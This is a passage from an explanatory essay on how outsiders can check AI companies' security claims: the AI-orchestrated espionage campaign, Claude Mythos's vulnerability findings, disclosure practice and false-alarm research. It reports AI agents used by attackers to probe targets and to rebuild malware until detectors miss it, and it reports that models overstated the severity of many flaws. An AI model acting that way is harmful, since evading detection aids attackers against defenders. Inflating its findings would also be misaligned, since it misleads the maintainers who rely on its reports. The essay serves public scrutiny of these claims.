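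Several other documents that appear to confirm Anthropic's account mostly repeat it. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* lists 26 techniques and cites the same source for all of them. In a letter asking Anthropic to testify, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) took its description of the attack from Anthropic's report. In its press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), the committee did use more cautious wording than Anthropic, calling the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

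Some retellings also introduced errors. Rob T. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* treats the campaign as established fact and describes about 30 American targets, although Anthropic had said the targets were around the world. CyberScoop wrote that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had claimed about 30 targets and only a handful of breaches. A reader who counted all these documents as separate evidence would be counting Anthropic's account several times.

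The silence of victims and governments is only weak evidence against the campaign, because organisations seldom announce that spies got in and governments often keep their evidence secret. Anthropic also sent Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team, to testify at the hearing in December 2025, which would have been an enormous risk if the company had invented the campaign. Somebody very likely used Claude to attack many organisations with little supervision. The attribution to China and the 80 to 90% figure depend much more on trust in Anthropic.

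### Later reports

By September 2026 the main AI companies were giving readers more to check, though they did so unevenly.

| Report | What a reader can look for | Evidence from outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Named malware and tables of techniques | ESET had already found one of the malicious programs |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Screenshots of social media posts | X had suspended some of the accounts on its own |
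| Microsoft, July 2026 | 12 dated indicators and ready-made searches | ReliaQuest had described part of the campaign |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Domains, a network address and app names | Microsoft had described one group's hotel attacks |

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) explains why Google had high confidence that criminals had used AI to develop the exploit it announced in May. The code contained long teaching comments, a textbook layout and an invented severity score, all typical of a language model. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google argues that models are good at spotting this kind of flaw, a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, but people find such flaws too. Google didn't name the affected product, so readers can't examine the flaw themselves.

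Google's approach to sharing indicators falls between full publication and Anthropic's private sharing. Google made the indicators for an earlier report, on attacks in late 2025, available to registered users, according to iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025*.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers propaganda rather than hacking. OpenAI banned two groups of accounts that probably came from China, one of which had used ChatGPT to write posts blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI would benefit if people associated opposition to data centres with China, which is a reason to treat its interpretation with care. But it reported that most of the posts got little or no response and that it couldn't establish which institution the second group worked for. These admissions don't help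 OpenAI's case, so they make the rest of the report easier to believe. The report also makes it seem less odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes indicators that the company would previously have kept private. For a network of fake dating apps, the report lists domains, a network address and app package names, and says Anthropic gave other details directly to Apple and Google. According to WDBO, it also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, which is some of what Easterly had asked for.

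The same report contains the best example of two companies seeing different parts of one attacker's activity. Microsoft had found the malware from the hotel Wi-Fi campaign and signs that a model wrote some of the code, but was still investigating how the hackers had got into the networks. Anthropic reported that the hackers had compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and had used stolen administrator passwords to redirect guests. It could also describe how AI agents checked whether security products recognised the malware, and rebuilt it until they didn't.

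The two findings aren't fully independent, since Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation. But ReliaQuest published before either of them, and anyone can search for Microsoft's indicators. Nothing comparable has been published about the 2025 campaign.

If attackers can rebuild detected malware automatically, future reports that list many file hashes but describe the method only vaguely may be of little use.

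### Whose attacks get reported?

Even a well-documented report covers only what its author can see. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen et al., 2020) compared the indicators that two leading companies sold to their customers. The two lists barely overlapped, and even for 22 groups of attackers that both companies claimed to track, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4%. When an indicator did appear on both lists, one company was on average about a month behind the other. Searching a network for one company's indicators and finding none is therefore poor evidence that the network is clean.

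Companies also choose what to publish. In *A Tale of Two Cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021) compared public reports by security companies with those of independent research centres. The companies concentrated on sophisticated attacks against prominent victims and neglected attacks on civil society groups, which usually can't afford expensive protection. The researchers attribute this to the reports' second use as advertising to customers who can pay. Part of the gap may also arise because security companies mostly see attacks on the machines they protect. A small charity therefore can't conclude from a lack of reports that nobody is attacking organisations like it.

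Both studies were about ordinary cybersecurity, but AI companies have the same two problems. Each company mainly sees misuse of its own models, so an attacker who runs an openly available model on their own computers may not appear in any report. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases for its September report and that they aren't typical misuse.

How cases are selected also affects the statistics in a threat report. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, used a risk score designed by Anthropic, and acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The increase gives Anthropic a reason to watch its users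 more closely, but a security chief can't use it to estimate how much more often attackers using AI will target her company.

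## How can a claim be checked when its details are withheld?

Outsiders can check parts of a claim while its details stay secret. They can confirm that a report existed on a certain date, see whether a software maker fixed the reported flaws, or rely on experts who have seen the evidence. None of these methods alone shows that a claim is true, important and typical of everything the company is withholding. Since April 2026, outsiders have tried several of these methods on Anthropic's claims about its model Claude Mythos. Their results look contradictory, mostly because they counted different things.

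Anthropic kept the technical traces of the 2025 espionage campaign private partly to avoid helping the hackers. The risk of helping attackers is greater when a flaw has not been fixed, because a specialist who doubts that it exists will want to know where it is and run code that exploits it, which is also what an attacker wants.

### What happens when the details come out

Even a description without code can help an attacker a lot. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws when given their public descriptions, but only one without them.

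But publication also puts pressure on software makers. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) studied flaws from the early 2000s and found that, at any given moment, a maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix once the flaw was public.

Full disclosure also speeds up attackers. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws disclosed to everyone at once with flaws disclosed through a more limited process. After full disclosure, attacks began earlier and reached more of the possible targets, although the total number of attacks was about the same. The effect was larger when many flaws were being reported, which is worrying for 2026, when AI has greatly increased the number of reports.

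Neither study isolates the effect of exploit code, because flaws can become public with or without it. But attackers can use published code within minutes. On 4 March 2024, somebody published a working attack on TeamCity, a tool for building software. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw the first attempt to use the flaw 22 minutes later, before most administrators could have installed an update.

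A short delay in disclosing a flaw can help a lot if the fix reaches people in the meantime. WordPress released a fix for a serious flaw on 26 January 2017 but didn't disclose the flaw until 1 February. Many sites had updated automatically by then. Attackers began using the flaw within about two days of the announcement and defaced roughly 1.5 million pages on sites that hadn't updated.

There is less evidence that exploit code makes owners of vulnerable systems act faster. In the Delft trial, owners who could try the attack on their own nameservers didn't clearly fix more of them.

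### Thousands of flaws, mostly out of sight

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It published technical details for only some of them. *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company refused to release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities. Instead, it gave access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

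Anthropic was worried about the number of flaws and also about what the model could do with them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn flaws into working exploits and combine these into complete attacks. If so, publishing a full list of unfixed flaws would have been dangerous. But in April, outsiders had only a handful of examples and had to trust Anthropic about the rest.

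### 271 flaws in Firefox

The strongest early support came from Mozilla, which said that Firefox 150, the version of its browser released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had identified. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier called the number extraordinary.

According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), 180 of the 271 flaws were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in all that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code. A company would be unlikely to put that many people to work on flaws that didn't exist, even if it might exaggerate a partner's success in a press release.

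Mozilla also released 12 of the detailed bug reports months earlier than usual so that outsiders could judge their quality. One of them described a 20-year-old flaw. Mozilla chose the 12 itself, in a way it calls somewhat arbitrary, so readers can tell that some of the findings were impressive but can't tell what a typical finding was like.

Mozilla usually assigns a high rating based on how the program crashes, without building an exploit, so the rating doesn't mean that the flaw alone is enough to take over a computer. Firefox also runs web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted process that limits the damage, so attackers generally have to combine several flaws.

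The count doesn't measure the effect of Mythos alone, either. Mozilla had fixed 22 flaws in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Between the two releases, Mozilla also greatly improved the software that directs the model, runs test cases and discards findings that it can't reproduce. Mozilla credits both the new model and the improved software, and nobody has published a comparison that separates their effects.

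### One flaw in curl, then a serious one

curl is a free program for transferring data that runs in billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), published in May, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described a very different result. He had signed up for access to Mythos but never received it, so somebody else ran the scan and sent him the report.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was primarily marketing, though he acknowledged that it might do better on other software. He later published the whole report, so readers can check his judgement.

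The scan also found about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Curl was an unusually hard target. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so many of the easier flaws were gone before Mythos searched the code.

Stenberg's later posts complicate his verdict. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl she had found with the company's new OSS Scanner, which checks open-source software. Under the right conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading data to it. Stenberg called it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time and rated it high severity, though he thought a successful attack unlikely. The team shortened its release schedule by two weeks to get the fix out.

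The next batch, 45 claimed vulnerabilities that the same service sent curl on 5 November, was much less useful. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Anthropic doesn't appear to say which model the service uses, so neither batch is strictly a test of Mythos.

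### Tests by the British government

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested what Mythos could do rather than counting what it had found. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model.

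In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. The second simulation is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

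These results make Anthropic's caution more reasonable. Anthropic didn't run the tests, and AISI sells neither AI models nor protection against them. But the simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. The tests also can't confirm that thousands of flaws existed in real software.

### 217 fixes or 629?

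On 9 November, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed seven months of Project Glasswing in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He reported that only 217 of 37,966 findings had been marked fixed, and called this a staggering failure.

Garrity took the 217 from Anthropic's public ledger, which had 7,349 entries. Another 4,866 had gone to the software's maintainers but weren't marked fixed, and 193 were still waiting. Of the rest, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes the 4,866 as almost 13% of the 5,276 entries that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn. The correct share is 92%, and the 13% is their share of all 37,966 findings.

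That larger total is a poor basis for judging fixes because it includes everything the models flagged, before anyone had checked it. Anthropic calls these findings "candidates". By 2 November the company had reported only 5,087 of them to maintainers, who can't fix problems they haven't been told about.

Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 fixes because it counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, but only 217 of those flaws have the status "fixed" in the ledger (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). The ledger may be behind. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity noted in September that the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. Between then and November, the dashboard gained 208 fixes and the ledger 15. Garrity's claim that fixes have stalled therefore depends on which source one uses, though Anthropic could have prevented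 the confusion by keeping the two consistent.

Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its review with an advertisement. He runs a small AI bug-finding project himself, so he isn't an impartial judge of how others use AI to find bugs.

Garrity's criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. An earlier check had found a similar problem. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real but agreed with the severity rating in only 62.4% of cases.

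Garrity also counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two, which he takes as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But a low number would also be a sign of success, because the project aimed to fix flaws before attackers found them.

### How can all of these results be true?

| Who checked | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
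| Mozilla, April | Mythos findings fixed in one release of Firefox | 271 |
| AISI, April | Complete takeovers of a simulated network | 3 of 10 |
| Stenberg, May | "Confirmed" findings that curl accepted | 1 of 5 |
| Outside firms, up to November | Reviewed findings that they judged real | 6,009 of 6,376 |
| Stenberg, November | Scanner findings that curl accepted | 5 of 45 |
| VulnCheck, November | Ledger entries marked fixed | 217 |

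Firefox is far larger than curl, which has 176,000 lines of code. Mozilla's engineers also used Mythos directly for weeks, with tools built for their own browser, while a third party scanned curl only once.

People also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Mozilla treats certain kinds of crash as high severity because an attacker might be able to exploit them. curl increasingly rejects flaws that appear only when a program combines options in ways nobody would use. In the November batch, curl accepted 11% of the findings as vulnerabilities, but 91% pointed to a genuine problem of some kind. The outside firms' 94% includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. A firm and a maintainer could therefore agree on every technical fact in the same reports and still give very different success rates.

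Even a count of CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for published vulnerabilities, depends on how the vendor groups flaws. Mozilla used only three CVE numbers for the flaws it found internally for Firefox 150, including the 271 from Mythos.

Mythos very probably found a large number of real flaws, but Anthropic's models probably overstated how serious many of them were. The results don't show how many of the remaining candidates are real. Only about 17% of the candidates have had an outside review, and these weren't a random sample, because Anthropic prioritised the findings that looked most severe.

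### Sealing a report for later

Anthropic's ledger lets outsiders check later that the company hasn't rewritten its claims. Anthropic computes each entry from a secret report as a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that defenders use to recognise malicious files.

In a toy version of this, an inspector has found a weak spot in a house and doesn't want burglars to know where it is. He writes down "roof" and turns each letter into its place in the alphabet, which gives 18, 15, 15 and 6. He multiplies the first number by 1, the second by 2 and so on, then adds the results to get 18 + 30 + 45 + 24 = 117. He publishes only the 117. After the owner has repaired the roof, he reveals the word, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If he claimed to have written "door", they would get 151 and know he was lying.

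The toy example has two weaknesses. The word "site" also gives 117, so a dishonest inspector could switch to it. A burglar could also test every four-letter word and list the ones that give 117. Anthropic uses the SHA-3-512 hash, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two reports with the same fingerprint. Guessing isn't practical either, because each sealed report contains a long description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a fingerprint of the attack code.

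Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an entry. Once the disclosure period is over, the company publishes the report, and a reader can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. A match proves that Anthropic had exactly this text when the hash first appeared in public. The ledger also shows a "date committed", which can be earlier, but that date comes from Anthropic's own records and the match doesn't prove it.

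A match doesn't prove that the report is correct either, because a company can seal a mistaken report too. A dishonest company could also seal a hundred guesses and reveal only the five that turned out to be right. Anthropic's rules make this harder to hide because hashes stay in the ledger even after the company withdraws a finding, which is how Garrity could count 419 withdrawals. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers never learn what was wrong with it, and most of the 37,966 candidates have no entry in the ledger.

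### Letting the recipient test it

Mozilla and curl could run the test cases on their own code. This is the best check available before publication, because the people who know the software best see all the evidence without any of it reaching attackers. Everyone else has to trust the recipient, though for open-source software only until the fixes are public and they can read them.

This method can't show how typical the recipient was. A company that got a hundred useless reports might say nothing, out of politeness or to stay in the programme. Stenberg's post is valuable partly because he published a disappointing result.

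### A deadline for the details

Coordinated disclosure sets a schedule for making a secret claim public. Under Anthropic's policy, maintainers currently have 90 days before the company may publish. In May, for example, Anthropic said that Mythos had found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, that would let an attacker forge security certificates and set up a convincing fake of a bank's website. The flaw is now public, along with a fix, so specialists can examine it.

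A deadline prevents a company from withholding details indefinitely, but only for flaws it has reported, because the deadline runs from when the maintainer receives the report. More than 32,000 candidates had not been reported by November, so no deadline applied to them. Some were wrong or duplicates, and many were unreported because nobody had had time to check them.

A published fix also reveals some of the withheld details. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces new vulnerabilities and fixes, many researchers feed them to AI models to look for similar mistakes. Attackers can do the same. Anthropic currently waits around 45 days after a fix before it publishes the details, and will generally wait 30 days for flaws reported from January 2027 onward. Either delay protects users less than it would have a few years ago.

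### Twenty-one cryptographers

Some claims are too difficult for most readers to check, even with all the details. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One described a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group assessed the results the same day. It had 21 members, several of whom had seen the findings in advance, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The group concluded that breaking the current standards this way would take at least 10³⁰¹ quantum operations. It expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum encryption.

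The panel answered most readers' question, which was whether they needed to do anything. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also published the main claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. That check doesn't cover whether a theorem matters to a bank, which the panel could judge. Nobody can run the attack because no suitable quantum computer exists, which is why the engineer Keegan Ryan, in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, called such findings hard to verify.

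Keeping the results secret until then led to a false alarm. Anthropic had shared them privately with cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major breakthrough was coming but wouldn't endanger systems in use. Two days later an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the panel's website without explanation, and many people concluded that AI had broken the encryption they relied on. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asking why Anthropic had left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people.

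Anthropic had a good reason to keep the review private, because until experts had examined the attack, it couldn't rule out that someone could extend it to real systems. But by the time rumours were spreading, it could have said publicly that it knew of no threat to deployed encryption, and let the panel confirm this, without giving attackers any useful information.

An earlier case shows the advantage of publishing everything at once. In April 2024 the researcher Yilei Chen published a paper that seemed to undermine lattice cryptography. TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* (2024) recounts that other experts found an error within eight days. Publication let anyone with the skill look for the mistake, not only the members of a review panel. But if the attack had been practical, publication would also have made it available to everyone at once.

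### An evaluator who sees more than the public

METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up.

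The claim was about the pace of AI progress, not a security flaw, but readers had the same problem. They could see METR's conclusion but not the main reasons for it. That conclusion gave them much more than Anthropic's word alone, because it came from a competent outsider that had seen the evidence. They still had to trust that METR had interpreted the data correctly and that Anthropic had shown it everything relevant.

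An evaluator is more believable if it sometimes disagrees with the company, as METR did when it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR also said what kind of evidence was missing from the public version, which helps because readers might otherwise have taken the remaining evidence for the whole case.

### Proving an exploit without showing it

In principle, a researcher can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an exploit works without revealing it. In a well-known illustration, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. A run of 20 correct answers therefore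 convinces him that the colours differ without telling him which ball is which.

For software, a researcher can prove that she knows an input that makes a program do something forbidden, such as leak its memory, without disclosing the input. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) produced such proofs for real flaws, including Heartbleed in an old version of OpenSSL. Making the proofs practical required revealing a little about which parts of the program the attack used.

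Such a proof removes almost all doubt about whether the exploit exists, but it doesn't show whether the program in the proof is set up the way people really use it or whether the forbidden behaviour would do much harm. curl's team could receive a flawless proof for each of 45 findings and still call most of them ordinary bugs. Attackers also learn from the proof that a particular program contains an exploitable flaw, which helps anyone with an AI model that can search for it.

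### When is withholding reasonable?

The case for secrecy is strongest when a flaw is serious, unfixed and easy to exploit once known. It weakens as the fix spreads, and it is also weak for attacks that nobody can carry out. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described its attacks on two cryptographic methods in some detail, because neither result affected systems in use.

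curl now applies a rule of this kind. Since 26 October, researchers have had to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, while high and critical ones stay private until the fix is ready. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws, but it lets more people help an overloaded team check the reports.

Secrecy also has risks. Nick Reese of New York University said in IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic's AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026) that a database of unpublished flaws would be a "big target" for governments and criminals. The flaws also may not stay secret. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, so somebody else had probably discovered at least some of them independently, and an attacker could have too.

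### Why readers discount what they can't see

Readers can accept that a company has good reasons for secrecy and still give its claim less weight, because a company that had misjudged a few dozen flaws might give the same reasons as one that had found thousands of serious ones.

As an invented example, suppose a reader initially thinks the two cases are equally likely. She expects a company to make the announcement 90% of the time in the first case and 45% in the second, so hearing it should raise her confidence in the first case only from 50% to 67%. Suppose a browser maker then fixes hundreds of the flaws, which she thought had a 30% chance of happening in the first case and 1% in the second. Her confidence should now rise to about 98%. She can reach this conclusion without seeing the withheld details, and she could doubt the original announcement without thinking anyone had lied.

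Outsiders have barely checked Anthropic's largest figure. In October the company said that its Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The number comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Many of these vulnerabilities are in companies' private software, which outsiders can't inspect, and the companies may never publish the flaws they fixed. The partners may well be right about their own code, but a security chief who wants to know how many dangerous flaws Mythos can find should rely more on Mozilla's figure of 271.

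## Does alarmism cost later warnings their credibility?

Alarmism can make people ignore later warnings, but less reliably than in the story of the boy who cried wolf. Studies of tornado warnings have produced conflicting results, and nobody seems to have measured the effect for warnings about AI. False claims have still done visible harm. The curl project stopped paying for bug reports after worthless ones overwhelmed its team, and MIT's business school withdrew a paper that linked AI to 80% of ransomware attacks. But some people who dismissed AI warnings in 2024 and 2025 were also wrong.

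### A false alarm isn't always alarmism

Alarmism means claiming more danger than the evidence supports, but a reasonable warning can also fail to come true. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a boy hears noises and says there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers find nothing and decide that he is always wrong. On the third day they ignore him, and a wolf eats them all.

The boy who cried wolf may have given accurate estimates. If he gave 20 warnings, each with an accurate 5% chance of a wolf, there would still be a 36% chance that no wolf came at all. But an alarmist could also say "5%" every day and defend himself with the same arithmetic. Three days are too few to tell the two apart, so the villagers would have done better to ask the boy what he had heard.

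So whether a warning is alarmist depends on whether the evidence supported it at the time, not on whether it later came true.

### What false warnings do to a busy reader

Suppose several sources each consider the same 100 possible threats in a year, and 10 of the threats are real. The administrator needs a day to act on a warning. Her company loses 30 days of work for each real threat she doesn't act on.

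| Source | Warnings | Share that are right | Real threats missed | Total cost if she acts on every warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of 9 real threats and 45 unreal ones | 54 | 17% | 1 | 84 days |
| Warns of 9 real threats and 9 unreal ones | 18 | 50% | 1 | 48 days |
| Warns of 4 real threats and 1 unreal one | 5 | 80% | 6 | 185 days |
| Never warns | 0 | – | 10 | 300 days |

The first two sources warn of the same nine real threats, but the first also warns of half the unreal threats, while the second warns of only a tenth. As a result, 17% of the first source's warnings are correct, compared with 50% of the second's.

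The administrator should still act on the first source's warnings if she has time, because a 17% chance of losing 30 days is an expected loss of five days, and acting takes one. But if she can spare only 18 days a year, she can deal with all of the second source's warnings and only a third of the first source's. If she can't tell which of the first source's warnings are real, she will catch about three real threats instead of the nine she would catch by acting on them all, and the total time she spends and loses will rise from 84 days to 228.

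In this example, alarmism does harm even though she trusts the source completely, because the false warnings use up the time she needs for the true ones. If she also stops believing the source, she may not even use her 18 days.

### Electric shocks and sirens

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the false-alarm effect, in which people respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved wrong. In experiments described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, he told participants to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them with another. They showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time.

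Less fear doesn't necessarily mean less protection, so he also ran experiments in which participants could protect themselves. The warnings came in stages, and participants had three minutes to act. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first stage began.

In other laboratory experiments, an alarm was right half the time or less, and most participants ignored many of its signals. They ignored far fewer when they could check whether an alarm was valid, even if checking took effort, though their workload also affected how they responded. If the same is true of security warnings, a source that gives readers something to check, such as indicators of compromise, may lose less credibility from its earlier mistakes.

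The wording of a warning may also matter. In an experimental game about whether to sound a siren, unqualified recommendations to sound it were vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect because they expressed false certainty. A forecast that gave both a probability and a recommendation had most of the advantages of each.

### Tornado warnings

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different shares of false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people than expected and injured 14% to 32% more.

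That is strong evidence that places with more false alarms suffer more casualties, but Simmons and Sutter didn't observe whether people had ignored the warnings. Their model controlled for other influences, but areas that are hard to forecast may still differ from other areas in ways it didn't include.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), came closer to measuring behaviour by interviewing residents within a month of severe weather about what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. By a rough calculation from the published results, a false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action.

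Most residents, however, thought false alarms were rare. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although more than half of the warnings in most of the areas had been false. People's perceptions of how often false alarms happened didn't predict what they did. False alarms seem unlikely to damage trust if people don't notice them, so something else about these counties may explain part of the result. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution.

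A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no effect in a 2016 survey of more than 4,000 residents of 12 southeastern states. The actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county didn't predict whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take it, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely notice more of the false ones.

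This null result is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. The average false-alarm ratio was about 88%, and around 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. A study can't easily detect the effect of false alarms when nearly everyone in it has had many of them.

Lim and colleagues cite research by Ripberger and colleagues in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service. The service has recently raised its threshold for issuing warnings, which has led to fewer false alarms, more missed storms and shorter notice, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons and Sutter's results suggest that such a change doesn't affect the total number of deaths, because false alarms and lead times had effects of about the same size.

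The false-alarm effect could be stronger among security practitioners than among these residents. Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes, while restricting an AI assistant can take days and annoy colleagues. Residents also mostly rely on a single public forecaster with nothing to sell, while practitioners hear from many companies that profit from concern. But no study has tested whether practitioners respond more strongly to false alarms.

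### Alerts that are true and useless

Security analysts have more experience of false alarms than almost anyone. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The 99% in the title is based on what practitioners said and isn't a measured rate. Many of the alerts that practitioners called false were what the researchers call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detected an activity, such as a large file transfer, that was legitimate in that organisation.

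Warnings from outside a company can fail in the same way. For example, a report about an AI assistant's file search may reach a company that has switched that feature off. An administrator who receives ten accurate warnings that don't apply to her may stop reading them, even though nobody has exaggerated. Senders can prevent some of this by saying in the first line which set-ups are vulnerable.

Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who cope by suppressing whole classes of alert. These analysts could plausibly miss a real attack, but these studies don't measure how often earlier false alerts lead to missed attacks.

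### Worthless bug reports

Software maintainers get a similar flood from people. In December 2024 Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python programming language, described a rise in worthless reports generated with language models. Such a report may describe a convincing attack on a function that doesn't exist. A maintainer may need hours to refute a report that took the sender a minute to produce.

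From 2019, the curl project paid more than $100,000 in rewards for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote that more than 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but that this share fell below 5% in 2025. The team then had to read at least 20 reports for each real one, up from about seven.

curl's developers first threatened to ban people who sent such reports and to ridicule them in public. They then ended the rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive. Honest researchers lost their payments too, so the cost of other people's false claims fell partly on them.

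But the curl team was still willing to believe AI-assisted findings. It fixed hundreds of problems that people had found with AI tools while the flood was at its worst, and later accepted the serious flaw that Anthropic's scanner found. Maintainers can test each report instead of judging it by the reputation of AI reports as a whole, but readers usually can't test a forecast or a statistic this way.

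### How 80.83% of ransomware became "AI-driven"

The clearest recent case of alarmism about AI and security is *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues dated 10 April 2025. It reported an analysis of more than 2,800 ransomware incidents and attributed 80.83% of them to attackers who used AI. Two of its four authors worked at Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research programme at MIT's business school, and the other two worked at Safe Security, which sells AI-based software for measuring cyber risk.

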